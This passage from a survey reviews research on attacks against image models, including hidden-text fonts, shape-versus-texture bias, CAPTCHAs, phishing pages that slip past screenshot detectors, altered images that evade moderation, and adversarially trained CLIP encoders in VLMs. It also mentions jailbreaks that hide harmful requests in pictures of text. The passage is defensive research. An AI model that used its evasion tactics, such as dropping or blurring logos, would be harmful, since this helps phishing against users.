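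Large models can therefore also be weak at reading coarse text. But shrinking the pictures didn't help Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, even though the Qwen scores show that much of the text was still legible at 40 pixels, so something other than fine detail must be limiting these two models. Nearly all the pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. Peng and colleagues suggest that this may affect the ranking, because Qwen3.5-9B did better than Claude on the Chinese characters and about the same on the Latin letters.

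### Telling the model that there is a second text

Reports conflict on whether flagship models can read the Decoy Font's hidden message. Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI* repeats the maker's claim that Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could not. On Hacker News, two people quote replies in which GPT-5.6 Sol gave both "SORRY ROBOT" and "HAPPY HUMAN". One had asked for a hidden message, and the other doesn't show the question. A third person asked GPT, Gemini and Claude for the text in the picture, and all three gave the same answer. When the person told them there was a second, hidden text, GPT-5.6 found it, Gemini found part of it and Claude found none.

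These are single attempts with a published example. One GPT-5.6 reply named the font and its maker, so the model may have known or looked up the answer instead of reading it. Chatbots can also have image-resizing tools, which the models in DecoyBench lacked. A fair test would use new word pairs and record whether the model edited the picture.

The font offers little protection against software that collects text from websites, because the underlying characters are still ordinary text that a program can copy directly. The trick works only when the text is read from a picture, such as a screenshot. In the downloadable version, the outlines spell gibberish, which Dezeen reports some chatbots treat as suspicious. A writer who wants a believable decoy has to compose one in Mixfont's web application.

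### A cat with an elephant's skin

Researchers had noticed years earlier that networks rely on fine detail where people rely on overall form. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best known has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

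The team made 1,280 such pictures with style transfer, a method that keeps the layout of one image and gives it the surface patterns of another. The shapes and textures came from 16 everyday categories, including bears, bottles and clocks. The team used only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly, so that a network's choice would reflect a preference and not a failure to recognise the shape or the texture. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer.

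When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%.

Networks may rely on texture because it is enough to do well in training. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that adds up evidence from squares of 9 by 9 pixels, without using how the squares fit together. Its top five answers included the correct ImageNet label for 70% of photographs. The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made surface patterns useless as clues. On the repainted pictures, the same type of network had the correct label in its top five only 10% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the cat-and-elephant test, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.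 The reliance on texture therefore came largely from the training pictures, not the network's design.

### Whether the test measures texture at all

Researchers have since disputed what these numbers mean. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the style transfer copies colours and small shapes along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the network receives more texture than shape. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

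Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up smaller parts such as an ear or a wheel. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 83% with the 3-by-3 shuffle. With the 6-by-6 shuffle it kept only 28%, while the 20 people in the study kept 76% of theirs.

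They conclude that these networks depend on local shape and not on texture. The claim about shape is better supported than the claim about texture, because by their own measurements a nearly identical filter setting left about half of the texture in place. The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that older convolutional networks depend heavily on small pieces of the picture, and that people cope without those pieces much better than the networks do. They differ on whether to call an ear-sized piece a texture or a shape.

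Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, find a different fault, which is that many of the 1,280 pictures are unclear. When they asked people to name the texture, the answers agreed only weakly. Convolutional networks given all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of 16 categories named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither. The usual shape score ignores those answers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores 80%, the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A rising score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

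### How far newer models have moved towards shape

Subject to that caution, shape scores on the original test have risen. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that vision-language models chose the shape 53% to 74% of the time in a multiple-choice test, and that the large version of CLIP did so about 60% of the time. Changing the wording of the question moved one model's score between 49% and 72%, and models were easier to push towards texture than towards shape. An ordinary classifier can't be steered this way because it takes no instructions.

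The move towards shape comes from how developers build and train models, so not all recent models show it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision encoders still rely mainly on texture, and that using language in training shifts them towards shape, although it tested this on a small set of pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate pictures rely on shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do.

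The largest change came from imitating how human sight develops. Babies see the world blurred, with little contrast or colour, and their sight sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) degraded a network's training pictures in the same way and gradually improved them, following measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. This raised ResNet-50's shape score from 34% to 90%. A network trained on a milder version scored 70% and was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained in the usual way.

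Blur mattered less than one might expect from the hybrid images. In a smaller experiment, imitating only the development of sharpness raised the score from 34% to 41%, while imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity raised it to 73%. The team argues that the strongest contrasts in a picture mostly follow the outlines of objects, while the weak ones are mostly texture, so filtering out the weak contrasts removes texture in a way that blurring alone does not.

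A model can score well on the cat-and-elephant test and still fail to find a shape hidden in a scene. Lu, Thorat and colleagues also used 6,874 pictures in which the parts of a scene form a simple shape. Their network identified the shape in 36% of them. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which scores well on the cat-and-elephant test, identified it in 14%. GPT-4o found the shape in 15%, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21% and Llama 4 Scout in 12%, even when prompted to look for it. All three are now old models, but the flagship models that Peng and colleagues tested in 2026 had similar trouble with hidden text.

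A preference for shape over texture would not determine what a model reads in the Decoy Font either, because both layers consist of letter shapes. The layers differ in scale, and a network could rely entirely on shape and still output only the text formed by the sharp outlines. The font also differs from a typographic attack, where the conflicting readings come from a word and an object rather than from two sets of letters.

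### CAPTCHAs

The CAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to type distorted letters, is the oldest deliberate use of pictures that people can read and machines can't. Two groups invented it independently in 1997. The name dates from 2003 and stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The distorted letters were hard for software because it had to recognise each one in many forms, find where one ended and the next began, and use the whole word to resolve doubtful cases.

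The CAPTCHA's inventors expected that either no program would pass it, giving websites a reliable test, or one would, meaning that somebody had solved a hard problem in AI. Programs solved distorted text first. In 2014 Elie Bursztein and colleagues presented a general solver that worked on many popular versions. By 2018 another team could consistently solve all 11 text CAPTCHAs then in use on the 50 most popular websites, with as few as 500 real examples for training. Picture puzzles, such as choosing the cats from a set of cats and dogs, were meant to resist programs for longer. But bot owners can also use services that pay people to solve the puzzles, and in 2010 a million solutions cost as little as $1,000.

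CAPTCHA services therefore no longer depend mainly on the puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA rates visitors by their browser and behaviour and shows pictures only to those it rates as risky. In 2026 Google announced that new versions would have users scan a code with their phones.

Eric Lu has suggested using the Decoy Font for CAPTCHAs. The DecoyBench results suggest that this would fail quickly, because a bot could shrink each picture to 64 pixels and pass it to an inexpensive VLM. A website could vary the size of the letters so that no single reduction always worked, but the bot could try several. Visitors with poor eyesight may also be unable to read either layer, and a text alternative for them would give the bot the answer too.

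## What attackers do in practice: phishing pages and moderated images

Attackers tend to choose the cheapest method, as bot owners do when they pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that research on pixel noise has largely ignored this. They list more than fifty defence papers that assume much the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small perturbation budget. They doubt that many real attackers face these limits.

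### What an attacker has to preserve

They sort attackers by what the picture must still do after the attack:

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given picture | None found |
| The content of a given picture | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An appearance that arouses no suspicion | Disguising a banned visitor's face while guards are watching |
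| A message or function | Putting an advert in the image of a spam email |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with obvious cropping or a wide border. A compromising picture posted to harass someone has to show that person clearly, but it can look altered. A spammer can make the whole image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

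The team looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found none. A less noticeable change can still help, because the attacker can deny it more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But if an invisible change doesn't work, the attacker can try a visible one, and a norm-bounded test leaves that option out.

Papers on defences often use the stop sign as an example. Designing stickers that fool a classifier takes time and expertise, and the stickers may not work on the software in a real car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works, since the car then has no sign to read. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to design vehicles that can cope with a missing sign anyway.

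### Attacks outside the budget

Gilmer and colleagues used Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to test whether protection against norm-bounded changes helps against an attacker who only has to preserve the content. Their attack left each digit and a narrow margin around it unchanged but could alter the background without limit, and it reduced the network's accuracy to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the network's weights or training, and typically needed only six attempts to find an error.

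An even simpler attack is to submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and adversarial training can make it easier. The attack would succeed more than twice as often against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues as against the same design with ordinary training. Later defences have reduced this disadvantage.

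### The case for studying small changes

In the paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of its authors, disagrees with this last argument. He argues that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. If a network has no defence, the fast gradient sign method can find an error near almost any picture, and the altered picture often fools other networks too.

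On his view, developers should choose between models by estimating how often they will face an attacker:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on untouched pictures + p × accuracy under attack

Here p is the share of pictures that come from an attacker. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network scores 95.2% on untouched pictures and about 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained one scores 87.3% and 45.8%. The two have the same expected accuracy when p is about 15%, and below that the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. For a different defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. But these figures cover only attackers who use pixel noise, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that there are many.

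Another argument for the research is that small changes are easy to define and measure. According to Gilmer and colleagues, norm-bounded noise was intended as a toy problem in the 2014 paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, in the hope that solving it would also solve harder ones. They say this hasn't happened, because the best defences train directly against the chosen measure. Measuring robustness has also been harder than expected. By 2018, researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their papers claimed.

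The best argument for defending against small changes is that a change too small to see can't alter what a picture shows, so a network must resist such changes if it is to withstand every change that preserves the content. But few systems need to be that robust. The owner of a copyright filter may gain more by making it handle crops and borders, even if it still fails against faint noise that no pirate has tried.

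### A contest without a budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. The organisers chose this task because people can do it reliably and ordinary networks can get every normal test picture right. Attackers would receive the full model, including its weights and training code, and could submit any picture.

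Without a limit on pixel changes to guarantee the correct label, people would have to judge each attack. An attack would succeed if all the judges agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird, for example, and the model confidently answered "bicycle". Models could decline to answer on any of the attackers' pictures, but to stop them from declining everything, the rules required them to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. One confident mistake would break a defence, and half the prize money would go to the first defence to last 90 days.

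The organisers started with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that searched for pixel changes and one that shifted and rotated the picture. They expected many defences to do well by adapting to these attacks without resisting others. They planned to open the full contest only once defences could reliably beat the warm-up. They had not yet set the size of the prize when they published the rules.

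### Phishing pages that get past a detector

A phishing page imitates the website of a well-known company to steal passwords or other private data. Some security software tries to detect these pages from screenshots, which gives criminals a reason to fool image recognition.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one company's phishing detector works. Neural networks compare a page with the genuine pages of many brands and give a confidence score for the closest match. If the score is high but the page isn't genuine, the system treats it as phishing. If the score is low, the system treats the page as harmless, since it may belong to a company the system doesn't cover. Pages with scores in between go into a queue for staff to check.

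In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022, supplied by a security company whose detector could not classify them with confidence. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a small number of the others more closely and released screenshots of 100 evasive pages, which used tactics such as blurring the logo or adding a pattern to the background. These tactics are decades old but still worked against a commercial neural network.

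Later papers describe all 9,000 pages as evasions or false negatives, which is fair in that the detector didn't block them automatically. But Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers couldn't have predicted, so the figure isn't a count of deliberate attacks on image recognition.

Some detectors find the logo on a page, identify the brand, and check whether the web address belongs to that brand. A PayPal logo at an address that PayPal doesn't own is strong evidence of phishing. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, analysed 6,000 detection failures by hand and found that attackers often don't need to disguise the logo. If they leave it out, the detector has no brand to check the address against. The detector then lets the page through because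 it shows no recognisable brand, even though the network hasn't misread anything.

Ji and colleagues also found that detectors fail when companies redesign their websites or logos, because the detectors' lists of genuine examples go out of date. An attacker who copies the new design benefits without needing to know anything about the detector.

### What an attack costs

Real attackers have to consider their own time as well as computing. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so using fewer queries may have taken the winners more time.

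Researchers seldom measure what attacks and defences cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's work.

Attackers also rarely face a model on its own, as Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Facebook's spam detector, another of Apruzzese and colleagues' cases, has four layers. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Neural networks are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may not know which action triggered a response. This seriously hinders black-box attacks that improve a picture step by step,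 because they need many clear answers.

In a tweet that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argues that the main cost is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving a common mark that defenders could recognise. He says that computing an adversarial example is not the expensive part.

### Do people notice the changes?

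A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots of real and phishing pages to 470 people in the United States and told them to look for phishing. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The others saw real pages that had got past a commercial detector, along with pages that the researchers had altered in one of four ways. Participants could explain each answer, and the last column shows how many of the explanations that the researchers analysed correctly pointed to the alteration:

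| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing | Explanation named the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% | not applicable |
| New background image | 50% | 4% |
| Extra images at the bottom | 53% | 13% |
| Password visible as the user types | 56% | 8% |
| Typing errors | 85% | 74% |
| Real page that got past a commercial detector | 63% | not reported |

A new background changes far more pixels than a few misspelt words, but people noticed it much less. The number of pixels changed is therefore a poor guide to whether a change will make someone suspicious. People probably expect a company to change its background from time to time but not to misspell its own name.

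Real phishing pages that had evaded the detector were easier for people to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, which suggests that evading a detector makes a page less convincing. However, the two groups came from different sources, so the evasive pages may just have been worse imitations. The typing errors might also have made participants more suspicious in general, but this effect can't have been strong, because the same participants did no better than usual on pages with a new background.

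Evasion can help attackers even if people spot evasive pages more often. Yuan and colleagues' detector caught 98% of phishing pages in testing. If the other 2% get through and people miss 49% of those, about 1 in 100 ordinary phishing pages succeeds. If every evasive page gets through and people miss 37%, as they did with the real evasive pages, 37 in 100 succeed. The calculation is illustrative, because the real pages had evaded a different detector and people behave differently when nobody has warned them.

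The four laboratory alterations were also not attacks on image recognition. Yuan and colleagues' detector examined the page's code, and they kept only altered pages that got past it. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) also analyses a page's source code, using a small language model that runs in the browser. Blurring a logo wouldn't directly affect such a detector, but attackers could change the code instead.

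Draganovic and colleagues showed 18 phishing pages and two genuine ones to 126 people who didn't know the study was about phishing. The phishing pages had all got past a commercial detector's stricter threshold. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each page belonged to a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who described themselves as keen on IT were as trusting as others at first but became more sceptical later.

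The ratings probably overstate how many people would have handed over a password. Someone might agree that a page belongs to a popular brand because it looks like PayPal, without considering whether it is genuine. The researchers also put the most convincing pages first, so growing suspicion is hard to separate from the declining quality of the imitations. Both studies found that people did worse on brands they knew well, or whose websites they visited often, which may be a sign of overconfidence.

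### Images altered to pass moderation

Attackers who try to get pictures past a website's moderation need viewers to still understand them. In *Stealthy Porn*, presented at a security conference in 2019, Kan Yuan and colleagues studied sexual images that advertisers had altered to get past automatic filters. They found more than 4,000 of these among about four million pictures from social media. The advertisers had added distortion and noise that anyone could see, but left enough of the picture clear to attract customers. Gilmer and colleagues had predicted something close to this for an attacker who only has to preserve the content.

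In a more recent example, Peng and colleagues took pictures with hidden lettering from a real content-moderation system. Judging by these pictures, people already seem to be using image generators to hide text from moderation software. The sender loses little because human viewers can still read the text.

A moderated website also gives attackers few chances to experiment. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a site might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited picture, and that other users can report pictures the software misses. An attacker would need a new account for each failed attempt, which makes it hard to test many slightly different versions. Gilmer and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to study attackers who can query the model only a few times, although most research assumes full access to it.

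### Attacks that nobody would notice

None of this proves that criminals never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved an adversarial example. But people can only report attacks they notice, and a successful pixel-noise attack may leave no visible sign. A company that finds its model misclassified a picture may still treat this as an ordinary mistake.

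The phishing sample has similar gaps. The researchers identified attackers' tactics by looking at the pages, so they would have missed faint noise in a logo. If the company's detector worked like the one Draganovic and colleagues describe, the sample also contained only pages with middling scores. An effective attack would have lowered the score until the system treated the page as harmless, and nobody would have checked it. Such attacks are at least feasible, since Draganovic and colleagues cite work in which Lee and others fooled experimental logo detectors with changes people couldn't see.

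Apruzzese and colleagues claim in their title that real attackers don't compute gradients, but they conclude only that nobody can yet prove that attackers do. Their evidence does show that simple tactics still work, so many attackers have little reason to try anything harder. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* cited their work as support for saying that there was no concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. These detectors examine network traffic instead of images, and outsiders usually can't see their gradients or send them test queries.

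Automated tools could change this by making varied attacks easier to produce. *Visual obfuscation*, from the security vendor Push Security, reports that some phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building phishing pages, can now vary the layout, background, logo and colours almost without limit. These kits automate part of the work Berlin called expensive, producing many attacks that don't look alike. The vendor's undated web page gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how common the kits are.

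As Push Security describes them, the kits vary pages without measuring how a detector responds, so they resemble Gilmer and colleagues' random lines more than a gradient attack. If a kit also recorded which versions got past the detector and made more like them, it would be optimising its pages without gradients, using a black-box search similar to the one that chose the wording and colours of CHAI's signs.

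## Which defences carry over from one kind of attack to the other

A phishing kit that varies its pages automatically can switch from blurring a logo to changing the background as soon as the blurring stops working. A defence that stops only one kind of change may therefore do little more than delay an attacker. It is more useful if it carries over, meaning that it also protects against attacks it was not built to stop. Researchers have measured this carry-over most thoroughly for adversarial training.

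### Training against one kind of change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, each copy against one type of attack at one strength. They then tested every copy on 32 attacks of five types. Three types limit the L∞, L2 or L1 norm of the change, where the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The fourth alters the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store a picture, and the fifth warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber and stretched.

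Training against strong warping helped networks resist it but lowered their accuracy against every other type of attack, including pixel noise. Training against L2 noise worked better overall. Compared with L∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy on L∞ noise and higher accuracy on everything else.

A few months later, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) added computed fog, snow and a texture of short stripes. To compare attacks of different strengths, they scored a network against an attack A as follows:

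score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths of A) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

If a network's six accuracies total 180 and those of networks trained against the attack total 400, the score is 45. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks not used in training: L1 noise, warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and stripes. Budgets are in steps on the 0–255 scale.

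| Training | Accuracy on untouched pictures | Score against L∞ noise | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, length 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ and L2 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

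Training against L∞ noise with a small budget tripled the score on unseen attacks, so some protection carries over. With larger budgets, the score against L∞ noise kept rising for a while, but the score on unseen attacks fell. A developer who tested only L∞ noise would choose the network trained with a budget of 16, although the one trained with a budget of 4 scores higher on unseen attacks. Training against both L∞ and L2 noise took twice as much computing as training against L2 noise alone and gained 0.2 points.

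L2 training may carry over better because an L2 budget lets the attack concentrate its change in one area, so the network also learns from some strong local changes. But even the best score is only about half what networks trained against each attack achieve.

Kang and colleagues also tested networks without adversarial training. One was a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, which Geirhos and colleagues used to make networks rely on shape. It scored 2.9 against L∞ noise and averaged 14.6 on unseen attacks, only slightly above the 2.7 and 13.2 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Relying on shape as people do evidently gives a network almost no protection against noise. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary edits to each picture, raised the average on unseen attacks to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on untouched pictures.

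People can see the fog and the snow, but a program still computes them from the network's gradients. The optimised snow is lighter than heavy random snow and does more damage. These experiments show how well adversarial training carries over to visible attacks, but they do not test whether it carries over to attacks that a person devises.

### Why one network may not resist both

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that in one simple setting, no program can resist both L∞ and L1 changes. The program receives a list of numbers and must work out whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. One number is a strong clue that usually equals the label. The rest are weak clues, each mostly random but leaning very slightly towards the label.

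Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each leaning toward the correct answer by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Their total averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so a program that adds them up is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who may shift every clue by 0.04 can make them all lean toward the wrong answer by the same amount, and the program is then wrong about 98% of the time. This attack would not reverse the strong clue, since a shift of 0.04 cannot turn 1 into −1.

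An attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong clue by spending all of it there. The same budget would lower the weak clues' total only from 200 to 198. Each kind of clue is reliable against only one of the two attackers, and Tramèr and Boneh show that combining the clues doesn't help. Every program is wrong at least half the time, averaged over the two attacks.

Faint noise over a whole photograph resembles the many small shifts, and a sticker resembles the single large one. The proof doesn't cover photographs, which contain many strong clues, so it shows only that the conflict can exist.

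Experiments on CIFAR-10 found a similar conflict between defending against noise and defending against movement. The noise had an L∞ budget of 4/255, and the movement combined a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels. An ordinary network got 0% right under noise and 5.9% under movement. Training against noise raised accuracy under noise to 71.0% but accuracy under movement only to about 9%. Training against movement raised accuracy under movement to about 83% and left accuracy under noise at 0%.

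A network trained on both attacks classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could use whichever worked better on each one. The loss of accuracy is modest, but only when each attack stays within one category. When Tramèr and Boneh combined weaker noise with a smaller movement, accuracy fell to 56.0%. The computation needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and a developer has to specify them in advance.

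A network can also learn a defence that works against only one kind of change. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against L∞ noise had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold set by the training budget. Faint noise on the background has no effect, but an attacker can exceed the threshold by making a few background pixels bright. Attacks that follow gradients often miss this weakness, because the gradient is zero below the threshold. With attacks that don't use gradients, the network got only 6.8% of digits right when the attacker could choose among three norms. Thresholding may also explain why Gilmer and colleagues could fool a network of this kind by drawing a line across the digit.

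In 2020 Tong Wu, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik found that adversarial training helped very little against attacks closer to real life, including the stop-sign stickers and the computed eyeglass frames. Training on pictures with a small computed rectangle pasted in protected much better, which suggests that the training has to include changes of roughly the same form as the attack.

### Adversarially trained CLIP against patches

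Training CLIP against attacks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train a finished encoder a little further instead. TeCoA does this with labelled ImageNet pictures. FARE does it without labels, by training the encoder to give an attacked picture nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean version. The new encoder can therefore replace the original in an existing VLM.

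Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tested both encoders with universal attacks. A universal attack is a single pattern that a program computes once and adds to any picture. The program drew on up to 64 public CLIP encoders, and at each step it favoured those that the current pattern fooled least. The encoders under attack were not among them. The team measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed:

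success = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

The averages below cover eight collections of pictures. The first row gives the strongest version of each attack.

| Encoders under attack | L∞ noise | L2 noise | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary CLIP-type encoders | 75.6% | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| FARE | 13.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% |
| TeCoA | 6.6% | 27.0% | 95.8% |

FARE and TeCoA resisted L∞ noise with a budget of 12/255, although they were trained with a budget of only 2/255. They resisted L2 noise less well, and they resisted the patch no better than ordinary encoders did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training only on L∞ noise. That training changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255, so it did not prepare the encoders for a patch, which changes pixel values completely.

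The good results on L∞ noise also hold only for transferred attacks. Tests of FARE inside LLaVA show that an attacker who has the encoder's weights can do far more damage with less noise.

### Do such encoders resist misleading words?

Two recent sets of results seem to conflict. The first, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026), compared 22 models on pictures that mislead them without pixel noise. One collection, RTA-100, has 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached. On these, the six adversarially trained CLIP encoders (four from FARE and two from TeCoA) got 31.6% right, lower than ordinary CLIP.

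The same encoders got 34.17% right on ImageNet-A, again less than ordinary CLIP did. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that people identify about 90% of the time but that ResNet-50 networks consistently got wrong. The two kinds of CLIP performed similarly on the standard ImageNet test. Jia and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make CLIP more vulnerable to such pictures.

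The results are good evidence that protection against noise did not carry over to words, but weaker evidence that the training made the encoders easier to mislead with words. Jia and colleagues don't report how the encoders did on the same objects with blank labels, so some errors may come from failing to recognise the object. The low score on ImageNet-A, whose images have no added words or noise, suggests that this happens. Maps of which areas influenced the answer show that influence was spread more evenly over the picture in the adversarially trained encoders than in ordinary CLIP, but the words still affected the answer.

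The conflicting result comes from *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which Westerhoff and colleagues cite as showing that an adversarially trained encoder makes LLaVA much more resistant to several attacks, including typographic ones. This encoder had far more training against attacks than FARE or TeCoA. Its developers trained it on attacked pictures from a web collection of about a billion captioned pictures, then on attacked ImageNet pictures. Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA's language components to work with it, whereas FARE only replaces the old encoder.

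The next table shows how LLaVA performed with different encoders when the attacker had full access to the model. The caption score measures how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote, and can exceed 100. The reading test, TextVQA, consists of questions about text in photographs.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, noise of 4/255 | Captions, noise of 8/255 | Reading, clean | Reading, noise of 4/255 |
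|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 44.1% | 0% |
| FARE | 117.3 | 35.1 | 18.0 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Web-scale adversarial training, largest version | 110.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

Noise of 4/255 cut the caption score by 70% with FARE and by 31% with the more heavily trained encoder. Both did far better than ordinary CLIP, which became useless. But with the more heavily trained encoder, the model lost nearly half its ability to answer questions about text in clean pictures.

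That loss affects how to interpret a claim that a model resists misleading words. The model may weigh the word properly against the object, or it may simply be unable to read it. Poor reading doesn't guarantee resistance, since LLaVA also reads worse with FARE, and encoders of that type did badly on RTA-100. A model that fails on small print can probably still read a short word in large letters.

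The attacks differ too. RTA-100 shows ordinary objects with the wrong word attached, and a model scores only if it names the object. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute the typographic attacks in the LLaVA tests to a separate 2024 paper by Li and others. Malik and colleagues also test jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce harmful text, and they describe one kind that puts the harmful request in a picture of text. A model that can't read the request passes that test even if it recognises nothing in the picture.

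The two findings can therefore both be correct. Lightly trained encoders got worse when tested alone on labelled objects, while a heavily trained encoder got better when tested as part of a VLM on other attacks. Researchers could compare them fairly by running LLaVA with each encoder on the SCAM photographs, once with the word on the note and once with the note blank, and by also testing how well it reads. When Westerhoff and colleagues made this kind of comparison with CLIPA, an encoder without adversarial training, the sturdier encoder did not help.

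In a follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that applying adversarial training directly to LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder made the model worse on both clean and attacked pictures. The same training improved a model that already had a robust encoder, by 1.9 points on captions and 4.3% on questions about pictures. They argue that the language model cannot learn to cope with attacks while the visual features it receives are so easy to disturb.

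The encoder's training data mattered, as did its size. Before building any VLMs, Malik and colleagues checked how well a single matrix could convert each encoder's vectors into CLIP's. Encoders that had learned from attacked pictures with captions kept much more of their resistance after the conversion than those trained only on ImageNet labels. This may partly explain why results for one adversarially trained encoder don't hold for another.

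### Changing the picture before the model sees it

Some defences change the picture rather than the model. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each picture before giving it to an ordinary LLaVA. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, with little loss on clean pictures. They suggest that the noise mainly affects the encoder and depends on exact pixel values, which the transformations disrupt.

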